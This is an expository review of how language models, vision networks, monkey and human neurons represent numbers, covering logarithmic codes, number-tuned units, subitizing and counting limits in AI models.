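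The probes were too imprecise for exact arithmetic. In every layer, fewer than half of the predictions were within 1% of the true number. Models that add correctly need more precision than this, and there is separate evidence that they represent individual digits.

Cacioli compared the two kinds of spacing directly in Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct. The models read 26 numbers from 1 to 1,000 in five sentences, such as "The number 50 is a quantity". Cacioli averaged the activations for each number over the sentences, measured the distance d between all 325 pairs, and fitted three equations:

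linear: d = a + b |n₁ − n₂|

logarithmic: d = a + b |log n₁ − log n₂|

power: d = a + b |n₁^β − n₂^β|

In Llama's best layers, the logarithmic equation explained 83–88% of the variation in the distances, and the linear one explained 14–32%. The logarithmic equation fit better in all 16 layers of the second half of both models. It also fit better for durations from a second to a year and for lengths from a metre to 1,000 kilometres. It was also the better fit for Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, which Cacioli added later and tested only on numbers.

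The logarithm of the number accounted for 55–63% of the variation in distances, while number length accounted for 8–15%, so length was not the main cause. Nouns about as probable as the numbers showed no such pattern. Some other smooth compression might fit about as well as a logarithm, but equal spacing clearly does not.

So these models do have a compressed code, but it is less clear that efficient coding explains it. The power equation fitted best with β ≈ 0.01, which is much more compressed than the 0.23 that efficient coding predicts from number frequencies in text. Cacioli suggests that the models compress number so strongly because it has to share space with everything else they represent. A better test would be to train models on text with different number frequencies and see whether the spacing changes.

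The layout also varies with the task. Hu and colleagues gave their models sentences about quantity, comparison, order and arithmetic. In Qwen2.5-Math, different tasks used largely separate sets of directions, and the main directions for one task usually explained less than 20% of the variation in another. Yet the relations among the numbers remained much the same, and a linear mapping could convert most layouts into one another. The size effect was the least stable part. Hu and colleagues treated more similar activations as harder to compare, and by this measure the effect held in sentences like "A number bigger than two is three" but not in those about smaller numbers. A magnitude direction that works in one task may therefore fail in another.

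### Do models' choices depend on ratio?

*Numeric Magnitude Comparison Effects in Large Language Models* (Shah, Marupudi and colleagues, 2023) introduced the similarity between two numbers' activations as a proxy for how hard the numbers are to compare, and tested it in six small models, including BERT and GPT-2. On average, a straight line relating similarity to distance explained 95% of the variation. But the fit used the average of all pairs at each distance, which left only eight points and hid the scatter among pairs. The models also did not choose between the numbers, so the result concerns how they represent numbers internally.

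In *Cognitive Effects in Large Language Models*, Shaki, Kraus and Wooldridge (2023) had GPT-3 make comparisons by answering "yes" or "no". They measured its confidence as the probability it gave the right answer, divided by the total probability it gave the two answers. When they asked it to compare two numbers directly, it was too certain for any effect of distance to appear. When they first assigned the numbers to x and y and then asked about x and y, its confidence rose with the distance between the numbers. There was no such effect for letters of the alphabet, and GPT-3 was more confident about neighbouring months than distant ones.

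Cacioli made the task harder by asking, for example, whether "three dozen" or "twenty-eight" was larger. The 1,500 pairs had ratios from 1.05 to 3. The models also compared ordinary digits as a control.

| Model | Correct on mixed expressions | Weber fraction | Accuracy follows | Correct on digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 78.5% | 0.20 | Ratio | 99.9% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct | 83.9% | 0.18 | Ratio | 99.9% |
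| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 74.8% | 0.53 | Absolute difference | 50.0% |

The Weber fractions for Llama and Qwen look similar to the human range, which Cacioli gives as 0.10 to 0.25, but the estimates are very uncertain, with 95% intervals of 0.04 to 0.36 for Llama and 0.04 to 1.53 for Qwen. Llama's accuracy also changed much less with ratio than a person's should, rising from 75.2% at a ratio of 1.05 to 89.2% at a ratio of 3. If blur is constant on a logarithmic number line, a person with a Weber fraction of 0.20 would get about 57% right at the smaller ratio and almost everything right at the larger one. Many of Llama's errors may come from misinterpreting the expressions rather than from a blurred sense of magnitude.

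Mistral had the same logarithmic geometry but not the same behaviour, so a compressed code does not guarantee choices that depend on ratio. Cacioli suspects that Mistral's training to follow instructions did not connect the code to its answers. However, Mistral's 50% score on the digit control exaggerates the problem. Both Llama and Mistral scored above 97% on digit comparisons in another of Cacioli's experiments, so the wording of the control probably caused Mistral's failure.

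Llama and Mistral also performed at chance on durations and lengths, despite their logarithmic geometry for both. Mixed units are a likely cause here, since comparing a year with 200 days requires a conversion. Cacioli planned a version with a single unit but did not run it.

Ratio effects do not require training on human text. Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich (2026), in *Learning to Learn a Language*, trained a model with 300 million parameters only on artificial sequences from randomly generated programs. Given 8,192 example comparisons of three-digit numbers in its prompt, the model picked the larger number 97% of the time when the smaller was half the larger, and 68% of the time when the ratio was 14 to 15. This looks like Weber's law, but reading digits from left to right could produce the same pattern, because three-digit numbers never share a first digit when one is twice the other, but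 often do when their ratio is 14 to 15.

Across many experiments, the ratio between two numbers affects how people compare them, whether the numbers are shown as dots or digits. Whether ratio affects a language model's comparisons depends on the model and the question, and an effect on accuracy may have little to do with approximate magnitude.

### Does the code cause the choices?

To test whether the code affects models' choices, Cacioli found the direction that best predicted log n in each of several layers and shifted the activations along it while the models compared mixed expressions. At layer 5 of Llama, this changed the probability of an answer by 2.8 percentage points on average, about four times as much as a shift in a random direction. At layer 23, where the logarithmic pattern was clearest, the shift had only 1.2 times the effect of a random one. In Mistral, the shift had 2.9 times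 the effect of a random one at layer 13. At layer 22, where the pattern was clearest, the ratio was 2.3, but the effect itself was far smaller than at layer 13.

So the layers with the clearest geometry were not the ones that mattered most. But with only 26 numbers and 4,096 dimensions, many directions predict log n perfectly, and Cacioli may not have chosen the one the model uses. Late layers could also use magnitude in a way that shifting along a single direction would not disturb.

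Timing may explain part of the difference. Zhu and colleagues patched activations while Mistral-7B added four-digit numbers. Patching at the digits strongly affected the answer before about layer 14, but after layer 20 only patching at the last position did. If a model has already copied what it needs from a number, changing the activations at that number's position will have little effect, even if they encode the number in an orderly way.

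The same experiments include a clear case of the model not using a magnitude that a probe could decode. At each digit, the activations contain an approximate value for the part of the number read so far. In 5678 + 1234, Zhu and colleagues replaced the activation at the 7 with the one from the same place in 9999, where that value would be 999. The answer changed from 6912 to 6932, as if only the 7 had become a 9.

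Zhu and colleagues found the direction in a language model's activations that predicted its answer, and pushed the activations along it in layers 14 to 19. In 73% of 1,000 problems, the model then gave a larger answer. One answer rose from 6455 to 12515. This is good evidence that the direction affects the size of the answer. But any increase counted as a success, so the result does not show that the model reads an exact value from the direction.

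Models can also hold information about magnitude that their answers don't reflect. Yuchi, Du and Eisner (*LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, 2026) asked models which of two numbers was larger when only one was in scientific notation, as in 5.7 × 10² and 580. Seven open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters answered correctly 50–70% of the time after seeing one example. Probes on their activations picked the larger number 93–99% of the time. GPT-4.1, whose activations are not public, answered correctly 94% of the time.

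The comparison somewhat favours the probes, because they were trained on 8,000 labelled problems. After fine-tuning on the same problems, the models averaged 92%. Some of the original failures were also unrelated to magnitude, because Llama-2-7B chose whichever position had held the right answer in the example.

The probes may also have made the comparison themselves, by subtracting log b from log a for the two numbers a and b. But Yuchi and colleagues found that in four of the seven models, a probe trained to pick the larger number did much better on close pairs than one trained to predict log(a/b), which suggests that those models had already made the comparison.

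Yuchi and colleagues also tried to improve the models' answers by rewarding the models during fine-tuning for activations from which a probe could identify the larger number. This raised average accuracy from 91.6% to 94.8%, although Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct got slightly worse. Better internal comparisons seem to help most of these models answer. But Yuchi and colleagues did not alter the activations while the models were answering, so they could not tell whether the answers relied on the information the probes detected.

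## Neurons and network units tuned to number

The evidence for a compressed number line came from people's choices and from whole patterns of activation in language models, but neuroscientists can also look for it in single neurons. A neuron is tuned to number if it responds most strongly to one quantity, its preferred number, and progressively less to quantities further from it. A neuron that prefers four dots fires less for three or five, and less still for two or six.

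A common idealisation is a bell curve on a logarithmic scale:

R(n) = exp[ −(log n − log p)² / (2σ²) ]

where R(n) is the response to n objects, p is the preferred number and σ is the width. Even if σ is the same for every neuron, the curves get wider on an ordinary scale as p grows. If a neuron that prefers 4 responds half as strongly to 2 and to 8, one that prefers 10 responds half as strongly to 5 and to 20. Each curve also falls more gently towards the larger numbers. With even spacing and growing blur, the curves would also widen but would be symmetrical on the ordinary scale, so their shape can separate two codes that comparison tasks hardly can.

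### Recordings in monkeys

Nieder and Miller (2003), in *Coding of Cognitive Magnitude*, recorded from neurons in the prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead, of two rhesus monkeys. A monkey saw one to five dots, remembered the number for a second, and released a lever when a display with the same number appeared. Control displays confirmed that the monkeys were not relying on the dots' total area, circumference, density or arrangement. Of 352 neurons, 131 (37%) were tuned to a number during the first display and 111 (32%) during the delay that followed.

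Nieder and Miller then plotted the curves on four scales and measured how well a symmetrical bell curve fitted them on each scale, with 1 as a perfect fit.

| Scale | Monkeys' choices | Neurons during display | Neurons during delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.93 | 0.72 | 0.84 |
| Square root | 0.97 | 0.83 | 0.92 |
| Cube root | 0.98 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Logarithmic | 0.98 | 0.89 | 0.96 |

All three compressed scales fitted significantly better than the linear one, and on the logarithmic scale the width of the neurons' tuning curves hardly changed with the preferred number. This is good evidence that the scale is compressed, but five numbers are too few to establish that it is exactly logarithmic. The neurons' curves were about 1.5 times as wide as the monkeys' performance curves at every number. This constant ratio suggests that the neurons' tuning is linked to the monkeys' performance.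 Combining signals from many cells could explain why the monkeys were more precise than individual neurons.

These monkeys had practised the task, so training might have produced the tuning. But in *Neuronal correlates of a visual "sense of number"* (2013), monkeys that had never learned to judge number also had tuned neurons in the prefrontal cortex and in the ventral intraparietal area (VIP), a part of the parietal cortex where the signal appeared first. Gross (2007) recounts in *Neurons for Numerosity* that earlier studies had found a much smaller share of tuned neurons in parietal than in prefrontal cortex. In *Sensorimotor transformation of number in the primate parietal cortex*, about 10% of 247 VIP neurons were selective for number when monkeys saw the instruction to produce a certain number, and about a third were selective while the monkeys planned to produce it.

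Roitman, Brannon and Platt (2007), in *Monotonic Coding of Numerosity in Macaque Lateral Intraparietal Area*, found parietal neurons whose activity rose or fell steadily as the number of objects increased from 2 to 32, rather than peaking at a preferred number. The effect appeared within 100 milliseconds of the objects being shown. The researchers suggest that these neurons supply the input that gives other neurons their preferred numbers.

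The tuned neurons' contribution to behaviour is less clear. The review *Numerosities and Other Magnitudes in the Brains* describes experiments in which inactivating parietal areas made monkeys worse at judging colour as well as number. These areas might therefore serve attention or decision-making in general. However, an earlier lesion study by Sawamura and colleagues suggested that the tuned neurons matter for behaviour.

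### Dots and digits in the human brain

In *Single Neurons in the Human Brain Encode Numbers*, Kutter, Bostroem and colleagues (2018) recorded from 585 neurons in nine patients who had electrodes implanted in the medial temporal lobe, a region deep in the brain that includes the hippocampus. The patients added and subtracted numbers from 1 to 5, shown as dots in half the trials and as digits in the other half. While the first number was on the screen or in memory, 16% of the neurons were tuned to the number of dots, 3% to digits and 1% to both.

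The neurons' response to dots declined gradually with distance from the preferred number, while their response to digits dropped so sharply that neighbouring numbers produced hardly more activity than distant ones. From the activity of the tuned neurons, a classifier could identify which of the five numbers a patient had seen with 66% accuracy for dots and 39% for digits (chance was 20%). Its mistakes for dots were mostly near misses, but its mistakes for digits hardly depended on distance. Kutter and colleagues suggest that this difference in tuning is why people judge sets of objects approximately but treat written numbers as exact.

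Kutter, Dehnen and colleagues (2024), in *Single-neuron representation of nonsymbolic and symbolic number zero*, later tested the numbers 0 to 9. They analysed 801 neurons in 17 patients who judged whether numbers were odd or even. Of these neurons, 15.1% were tuned to the number of dots and 1.8% to digits. Only 15 neurons were tuned to digits, and about eight would pass the 1% significance threshold by chance, so the evidence for tuning to dots is much stronger. However, preferences estimated from half the trials correlated with those from the other half for both formats, so chance is unlikely to explain all the digit neurons.

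Dots and digits are coded almost separately, which does not fit easily with the triple-code model's single magnitude code for both. But the model places that code in the parietal cortex, and other regions may connect the formats more closely. In *Semantic Associations between Signs and Numerical Categories in the Prefrontal Cortex*, monkeys learned which shape stood for which number of dots, and many prefrontal neurons then preferred the same value in both formats.

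In the calculation task, no more neurons than expected by chance were tuned to the answer during the delay after the second number, when patients could already work it out. About 2% of neurons distinguished addition from subtraction, whether the instruction was a word or a symbol. The number neurons in these recordings therefore represented the operands but not the answer, which may form elsewhere in the brain.

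### Tuned units in vision networks

Artificial networks can help explain where such tuning comes from, because researchers control everything the network learns. Nasr, Viswanathan and Nieder (2019), in *Number detectors spontaneously emerge in a deep neural network*, trained a network to sort about 1.2 million photographs into 1,000 object categories. They then showed it 336 images of 1 to 30 dots, in three sets. One set had dots of random size and spacing, another kept total area and density constant, and the third used varied shapes but kept the overall outline the same size.

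A unit in the final layer counted as tuned if its response depended on number (p < 0.01) but not significantly on the image set, alone or in combination with number. By this test, 3,601 of 37,632 units (9.6%) were tuned. As in monkeys, more units preferred small numbers than large ones, and their tuning curves were more symmetrical on compressed scales than on a linear one. The curves' width grew with the preferred number on a linear scale but stayed nearly constant on a logarithmic one.

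Nasr and colleagues also trained a small second network to judge, from the tuned units alone, whether two images had the same number of dots. It was right 81% of the time on new pairs, where chance is 50%. When it made a mistake, the units' average response to their preferred number was 9% lower than on correct trials, and monkeys' neurons show a similar drop. However, the second network is much like a probe, so its success does not show that the original network uses number to recognise objects.

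Number tuning may not require training on objects. In *Number-selective units can spontaneously arise in untrained deep neural networks*, Jang, Kim and colleagues (2020) shuffled the weights of AlexNet, an early image-recognition network, which destroyed what it had learned. They still found units tuned to number. In *Visual number sense in untrained deep neural networks* (2021), the same group traced this tuning to units whose responses simply rise or fall with number. A unit that adds rising and falling responses can respond most to a number in between. Roitman and colleagues suggested a similar mechanism for the parietal cortex, but Nasr and colleagues found few units with rising or falling responses in their own network, and eliminating those responses left the tuning much the same.

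Training still changes how networks represent number. Wang and Varma (2026), in *Computer Vision Modeling of the Development of Geometric and Numerical Concepts*, trained ResNet-50, a standard image-recognition network, for 90 passes through its training images and tested it after each pass on images of one to nine objects. They measured the similarity of whole-layer activations, as Shah and colleagues had done for language models, rather than looking for tuned units. On this measure, distance and ratio effects were absent at first and strengthened with training. The size effect remained weak, and all three effects were poor on clip art and other naturally varied pictures. *Visual number sense for real-world scenes* also reports a difference between trained and untrained versions of AlexNet, with groups of units carrying number information in realistic scenes after training. An untrained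 network's tuning to dots on a plain background may therefore be of little use for other kinds of images.

Units tuned to number before a network learns about it may also contribute little to the network's later abilities. In *Learning-induced reorganization of number neurons* (2023), Mistry and colleagues trained a network modelled on the visual and parietal cortex to judge numbers of dots. Training greatly changed which units were tuned and how sharply. Ablation suggested that the units tuned beforehand were not critical to the representation the network learned.

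### Does selection create the tuning?

Zhang and Wu (2020), in *On Numerosity of Deep Neural Networks*, argue that units in the object-recognition network were identified as tuned to number because of a statistical mistake. Nasr and colleagues used only seven images for each combination of number and image set. When Zhang and Wu repeated the test with 20 images, the share of tuned units fell from 9.6% to about 2%, and with 80 it fell to zero. With the original number of images, 12.8% of the units in an untrained network also passed the test for tuning, and their average tuning curves closely resembled those of monkeys' neurons.

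Selecting units this way can make noise look like tuning. If someone records pure noise, picks the units with the largest differences between numbers, and groups them by the number with the highest response, each group's average curve will have a peak. But noise would not produce a gradual decline on either side of the peak. Kutter and colleagues compared real neurons with random tuning curves in 2018 and found the gradual decline only in the neurons.

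Chance also does not explain Zhang and Wu's results very well. With a threshold of p < 0.01, about 1% of units whose responses don't depend on number should pass the test, however many images the experimenter uses. In this network that would be about 380 units, not 3,601, unless the units' responses badly violate the test's assumptions. The share that passes should also not fall to zero as the number of images increases.

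A better explanation is that units pass the test only if the image set has *no* significant effect on their response. More images make small effects easier to detect, so a unit that responds strongly to number and slightly to dot size could pass with seven images and fail with 80. If so, Zhang and Wu's experiment shows that the units also respond to features such as size and density, but not that their response to number is an accident. The result is still a serious problem for the claim that the network has an abstract sense of number.

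Zhang and Wu take the result for the untrained network as proof that the method is faulty, whereas Jang and colleagues present the same kind of result as a discovery about how number sense could begin. The percentage of tuned units and the shape of their curves cannot settle the disagreement, because they would look much the same under either interpretation. A stronger test is whether the units help a network judge number in images unlike those used to select them.

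Zhang and Wu tried something similar with a network trained specifically to recognise the number of dots. About 60% of its units passed the test even with 100 images per combination, so units can meet the strict standard. The network was 95.6% accurate on images like those in training, but only 64.2% when the dots varied 50% more in size. Most of the errors were on larger numbers.

People's judgements of number also depend on size and density. In *Visual sense of number vs. sense of magnitude in humans and machines*, Testolin, Dolfi and colleagues (2020) gave people and deep networks the same comparison task, using images that let them measure the influence of features other than number. The networks reproduced human performance accurately. A network can therefore have some sensitivity to area and still resemble a person, but that sensitivity means its tuned units are not pure number detectors.

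### How Claude 3.5 Haiku counts characters

The closest known counterpart in a language model comes from a task without any written numbers. Lines in emails, source code and court rulings often break at a fixed width. To predict the next line break, a model has to track how many characters are on the current line, although its input consists of tokens of varying length. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. They used a separately trained dictionary to break the model's activations down into features, each active for certain inputs and with its own direction in the residual stream.

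Ten of the dictionary's 10 million features responded to the character count. Each was active over a range of counts and became less active on either side, like a tuned neuron. One was active from about 35 to 55 characters and another from about 45 to 65. The ranges were wider at higher counts, which Gurnee and colleagues compare to number perception in animals.

The upper edges of these two ranges are 25% and 20% above their midpoints on a logarithmic scale, which is roughly similar to the Weber fractions of 0.20 to 0.33 that Nieder and Miller calculated from neurons' tuning curves. The similarity may be a coincidence, since the edge of a feature's range and the threshold on a neuron's curve are different measures. Both ranges also span 20 characters, whereas a constant width on a logarithmic scale would extend the second to about 71. Two features with rounded endpoints are too little evidence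 to show whether the whole family follows Weber's law. Even if it does, the cause may be that low counts are more common, because every long line also includes them.

Gurnee and colleagues selected the ten features for their smooth response to character count, so the selection objection could apply here too. But they also averaged the activations for each count from 1 to 150 without using the features. The averages formed a twisting curve, and six dimensions captured 95% of their variation. A straight line would have to be very long to keep 150 counts distinct, while a separate dimension for each count would take up far too much space. The curve is a compromise between the two. As a side effect, the activations for two counts become less similar as the counts move apart, then point in partly opposite directions, and then become somewhat similar again. The monkeys' neurons did not show this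 pattern.

The model uses this curve to compute the space left on the line. Certain attention heads compare the current count with the width of earlier lines, rotating one curve so that each count lines up with a slightly larger width. These heads therefore attend strongly to the previous line break when the current line is nearly full. A single head would give similar outputs for 5 and 17 remaining characters, but the combined outputs of several heads with different offsets can distinguish the two. Later layers combine the remaining space with the length of the next word, and the model predicts a line break if the word is too long to fit.

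Gurnee and colleagues tested this account by changing the count inside the model. In one text, the line had reached 42 characters out of 50, and the next word, "aluminum" with its full stop, needed ten including the space. They subtracted the average activation for the true count and added the average for another:

h′ = h − μ(42) + μ(c)

Here h is the original activation, μ(c) is the average activation for a count of c, and the change can be confined to the six dimensions. This change was enough to alter whether the model broke the line. Removing the six dimensions had a large effect only where the next token was a line break, a much more specific effect than that of inactivating parietal areas in monkeys. These results are strong evidence that Claude 3.5 Haiku uses the curve to track line length, but they do not show that it uses the same features to add written numbers.

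## Seeing small numbers at once, and counting larger ones

An adult who glances at three coins almost never mistakes them for four, even though neurons tuned to number give only an imprecise signal. Psychologists call this fast, accurate judgement of small sets subitizing, from the Latin for "sudden". It works for up to about four objects, although *Numerical Cognition after Brain Injury* cites proposed limits from three to six. With more objects, people can make a quick estimate or count one by one to get an exact number, which takes longer.

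Response times start rising faster at about the same point. Each additional object adds roughly 40 to 100 milliseconds up to four, and 250 to 350 milliseconds after that. *Grouping Mechanisms in Numerosity Perception* takes the steady rise beyond four as a sign that people deal with the objects one after another. When the objects disappear too soon to count, people have to estimate, and their errors grow in proportion to the number, as Weber's law predicts. In the subitizing range, they are wrong less than 3% of the time, according to *Subitizing, unlike estimation, does not process sets in parallel*.

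### One system or two?

Subitizing might just be estimation that is precise enough for its errors to disappear. Suppose that a person's estimates of n objects have a standard deviation of wn, and that the person rounds to the nearest whole number. Then

P(correct) = P( |Z| < 1 / (2wn) )

where Z is a standard normal variable. With w = 0.1, at the precise end of the human range, the person would be right 99% of the time for two objects, 90% for three and 79% for four. People do much better than that on three and four.

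In *Does Subitizing Reflect Numerical Estimation?*, Revkin, Piazza and colleagues (2008) tested whether people recognize small numbers of items by estimating them. Adults named the number of items in brief displays of 1 to 8 or 10 to 80. Weber's law predicts that 3 and 4 should be as hard to tell apart as 30 and 40. But people were much more precise from 1 to 4 than from 10 to 40, so the researchers concluded that people use a separate mechanism for small sets.

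Lana Trick and Zenon Pylyshyn proposed in 1994 that the visual system can pick out about four objects at once, before attention reaches any of them. Beyond that, they argued, attention has to move from object to object. If so, distracting people should hardly affect subitizing. However, Vetter, Butterworth and Bahrami (2008), in *Modulating Attentional Load Affects Numerosity Estimation*, found that accuracy on small sets dropped severely when a second task took up more attention. Accuracy on larger sets fell too, so they argued that a single mechanism handles both subitizing and estimation. But *Subitizing but not estimation of numerosity requires attentional resources* (2010) found that only small sets need attention, which suggests two mechanisms. Both results count against the claim that subitizing happens before attention.

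Samuel Cheyette and Steven Piantadosi (2020) showed how one system could produce both patterns. They argued from efficient coding that a system with limited capacity should represent common quantities more precisely. If frequency falls as 1/n², the numbers 1 to 4 make up about 87% of all cases, so they get much of the capacity. Accuracy is then near-perfect for small sets, and errors are approximately Weber-like for large ones. Revkin and colleagues' experiment therefore rules out a single system with a constant Weber fraction, but not one whose precision depends on how common a number is. Cheyette and Piantadosi's account would be harder to defend if distraction really does spare large sets, since distraction should impair both small and large sets if they share the same capacity.

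### What counting requires

Rochel Gelman and C. R. Gallistel set out the principles of counting in 1978. The counter gives each item exactly one number word. The words come in the same order every time, and the last one gives the total. The items can be of any kind and can be counted in any order.

Children learn all this slowly. Even those who know the routine lose their place in large or untidy sets, and they do better when they point at each item or when the items are in rows. A correct total does not show that someone counted, because they could also have reached it by subitizing, making a lucky estimate or remembering a pattern such as the six on a die.

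### Objects in images

Vision-language models, which take images as well as text, were poor at counting objects until recently. In *Understanding the Limits of Vision Language Models*, Campbell, Rane and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and other models on images of 1 to 20 objects. Accuracy was very high for up to five objects and dropped sharply from six. In *Visual enumeration remains challenging for multimodal generative AI*, Testolin, Hou and Zorzi reported in September 2025 that even the most advanced models still could not reliably name the number of objects in an image.

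The best models now do far better. In *Give the Model a Finger*, Jia, Geng and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on dots and photographs, asking for only the number. For dots, the table gives the largest number up to which a fitted accuracy curve stays at 80% or more. For photographs, which showed 8 to 80 objects, it gives the percentage of answers that were exactly right.

| Model | Reliable up to (95% interval) | Photographs |
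|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 150 (100–200) | 52% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 150 (50–200) | 51% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 20 (6–50) | 24% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 7 (6–9) | 25% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 7 (4–9) | 23% |
| GPT-5 mini | 7 (3–12) | 12% |
| Grok 4.5 | 6 (6–15) | 14% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 6 (6–7) | 11% |
| Grok 4.20 | 3 (3–20) | 22% |

Most of these models did not answer in a single pass. Gemini 3.7 Flash generated a median of 480 hidden reasoning tokens per answer, and 3,146 for 150 dots, so it may well have been counting in its hidden reasoning. Jia and colleagues could not turn this reasoning off. When they turned it off in two other models, the reliable range fell from 7 to 4 in Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and from 7 to 2 in GPT-5 mini.

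Jia and colleagues studied how the models count by letting them place numbered tags on the image, much as a child points. On crowded photographs, Flash-Lite skipped 38% of the objects but tagged only about 4% twice. Children also skip more than they double-count. When told to tag the same dots in opposite orders, Flash-Lite reached the same total only 44% of the time, compared with 65% when it repeated one order. For Gemini 3.7 Flash the figures were 86% and 87%, so its totals hardly depended on the order. Gemini 3.7 Flash also seems to have used the tags, because when the researchers secretly removed one, it replaced the tag 84% of the time. But tagging rarely improved accuracy, and it made several models worse, mainly those that could not point precisely.

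### Why images are hard

Campbell and colleagues blame interference between objects. A model represents many objects with the same set of features, so it must track which colour goes with which shape and place. This is the binding problem, and people solve it by attending to one object at a time. In a search task, the models always found a green circle among red circles, however many there were. They were about 90% accurate at finding a green L among red Ls and green Ts when there were five objects, and got worse as more were added. People who are too rushed to search object by object show a similar decline.

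If interference also limits counting, objects that differ should be easier to count than identical ones. Campbell and colleagues found that they were, and that models did best when every object had its own colour and shape. However, they had asked the models to describe each image before giving the number, and distinct objects are easier to list without skipping or repeating any. Jia and colleagues, who asked only for the number, found that mixed shapes and colours lowered accuracy. Their objects reused a few shapes and colours, which could itself cause interference, so the two results don't necessarily contradict each other. Still, the evidence for interference is weaker for counting than for search.

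In *Unveiling the Visual Counting Bottleneck in Vision-Language Models*, Pang, Hou and colleagues (2026) place the problem later, at the step where the model turns a quantity into a number word. They trained a small model to count up to 99 characters in text but only up to 49 black stones on a Go board. It counted perfectly in both ranges, but its accuracy on images fell to zero at 50 stones. A probe trained on boards with up to 49 stones could still identify which positions held a stone on boards with up to 120. Pang and colleagues added up the probe's outputs themselves, so this shows that the model registered each stone, not that it represented the total. Better evidence that it represented the total is that it could correctly judge whether an image of 50 to 99 stones matched the length of a list more than 70% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

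Pang and colleagues report that the same step causes most of the failures in Qwen3-VL-32B, a much larger model. *NumerosityVLM* reports consistent findings. In seven open models, probes could decode the number of objects early in the vision component, while differences in accuracy were mostly associated with the language component. But Pang and colleagues used identical stones placed neatly on a grid, where interference had little chance to occur. Interference could still be a major problem in crowded photographs.

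### Letters, words and tokens

Tokenization makes it harder for language models to count letters in text. A model may receive "strawberry" as two or three tokens, none of which spells out its letters, and for a long time chatbots miscounted the r's. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) found that by November 2025 leading models answered the original question correctly but still failed on slight variations, such as a misspelling with an extra r.

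*SyntaxBench* (Larni, Nahed and colleagues, 2026) tested how well eight open models count the letters in English words. Without reasoning, accuracy fell from 97.7% for words of one token to 46.2% for words of six or more. With reasoning, it fell from 100% to 75%. Longer words usually take more tokens, so length must explain some of this. But across the benchmark's tasks, when models did significantly better on either English or random strings, it was nearly always on random strings, which split into smaller tokens.

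Hidden letters can't fully explain the errors, though, because the models nearly always got one-token words such as "terminal" right, and all the letters in those are hidden. The models have probably learned the lengths of common tokens and make mistakes when they combine several. Gemma4-31B, for example, gave 11 letters for the 10-letter word "undeclared", which it receives as "unde", "cl" and "ared". Claude 3.5 Haiku's character-count features show that a model can add up token lengths quite well when doing so helps it in training.

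Whole words are easier to count. In *The Position Curse* (2026), Qwen3.5 models counted lists of up to 20 items with 78% accuracy at 2 billion parameters, 96% at 4 billion and 100% at 9 billion. *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon* (2026) reported two results that tokenisation does not predict. Lists of words that split into more tokens can be easier to count than lists of common words, and different model families give different wrong answers to identical prompts.

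### How far one pass can go

A transformer can find a total without counting items one by one, because attention can combine many positions at once. In *When Can Transformers Count to n?*, Yehudai, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) proved that even one layer can count exactly if it is large enough. They gave two constructions for finding how often a token occurs in a text of n tokens. *Tokenization Constraints in LLMs* (2025) argues that transformers can't count in general, because counting takes a step for every item and a transformer has a fixed number of layers. That claim is too strong, since only counting one by one needs a step per item.

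One way for a transformer to count how often a token occurs is to give each of the m tokens in the vocabulary its own dimension. An attention head averages all n tokens in the text, so a token that occurs c times contributes c/n along its dimension, and an MLP can recover c. This requires at least m dimensions. Llama-3-8B has 4,096 dimensions and about 128,000 tokens, so its token vectors have to overlap. Once m is at least twice the number of dimensions, the error on some texts is at least of order √n.

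In the second construction, the head attends only to copies of the token in question. Attention weights add up to 1, so each of the c copies gets a weight of 1/c, and the MLP has to turn 1/c back into c. Neighbouring counts soon become hard to distinguish:

1/c − 1/(c + 1) = 1 / (c(c + 1))

The gap is 0.083 between 3 and 4 but only 0.0004 between 50 and 51. The MLP's width has to grow in proportion to n to distinguish these shrinking gaps. Trained models may count in some other way, but Yehudai and colleagues also proved that any transformer with a fixed size and bounded weights must fail on some sufficiently long texts. In their tests, Gemini and Gemma models counted well when the text contained only two kinds of token and worse as the vocabulary grew.

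*A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (Dai and Fan, 2026) measured the limit of reliable counting in 205 models by having them count strings of identical items. The median model was reliable up to 50 items and the best up to 627. Accuracy then typically fell from above 80% to below 20% over a range one tenth as long as the limit. Wrong answers were often round numbers or off by exactly 100. In six open models, a signal in the early layers still rose with the true count beyond the limit, though less precisely, while the corresponding signal in the last layer fell. As in Pang and colleagues' model, these models contained information about quantity that did not reach the answer.

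### Writing the count out

Written steps let a model count one item at a time. *Counting Ability of Large Language Models and Impact of Tokenization* (2024) argued that this allows perfect counting under ideal conditions. In practice, accuracy depends on what the model is counting.

In *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations*, Shan, Hu and colleagues (2026) scattered records of cities and their scores through long passages and asked twelve groups of models to count the records. Without reasoning, median accuracy in the shortest passages was 100% for 3 records, 30% for 10 and 0% for 20. Reasoning raised average accuracy by 28 to 63 percentage points, depending on the group.

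Shan and colleagues looked inside Qwen3-8B to see why. When the model answered directly, its attention heads attended to all the records at once. When it reasoned, they moved to the next record at each step. A classifier using the activations at each record could identify the running count 46% of the time without reasoning and 98% with it. Errors still accumulate. If each step fails independently with probability γ, the chance of a correct total for N records is (1 − γ)^N, which is only 82% for 20 records at a 1% failure rate.

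Yet when Dai and Fan tested 77 models with and without reasoning, they found no median improvement from reasoning, although it used 224 times as many tokens. The likely reason is that the items to be counted were identical. A model that writes down a city's name can find that record again and move on to the next, but writing "37" does not identify any particular "a" in a row of them. The model therefore cannot mark each item once, as a person could by crossing it off with a pencil.

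The same difference appears with images. Jia and colleagues asked Gemini 3.7 Flash to count 80 or more dots step by step. In 6 of 30 answers it tallied the dots row by row, and all 6 were exact. In the other 24 it estimated the number in each region and added the estimates. Those totals were right 8 times and about 7 too low on average.

### Do models have a break at four?

At first sight, some models appear to subitize, or see small numbers at once, as people do. All nine models Jia and colleagues tested were close to perfect up to four dots, and the 2024 models' accuracy fell just above the human limit. *Counting Circuits* (2026) concludes from the behaviour and activations of vision-language models that they subitize and estimate much as people do.

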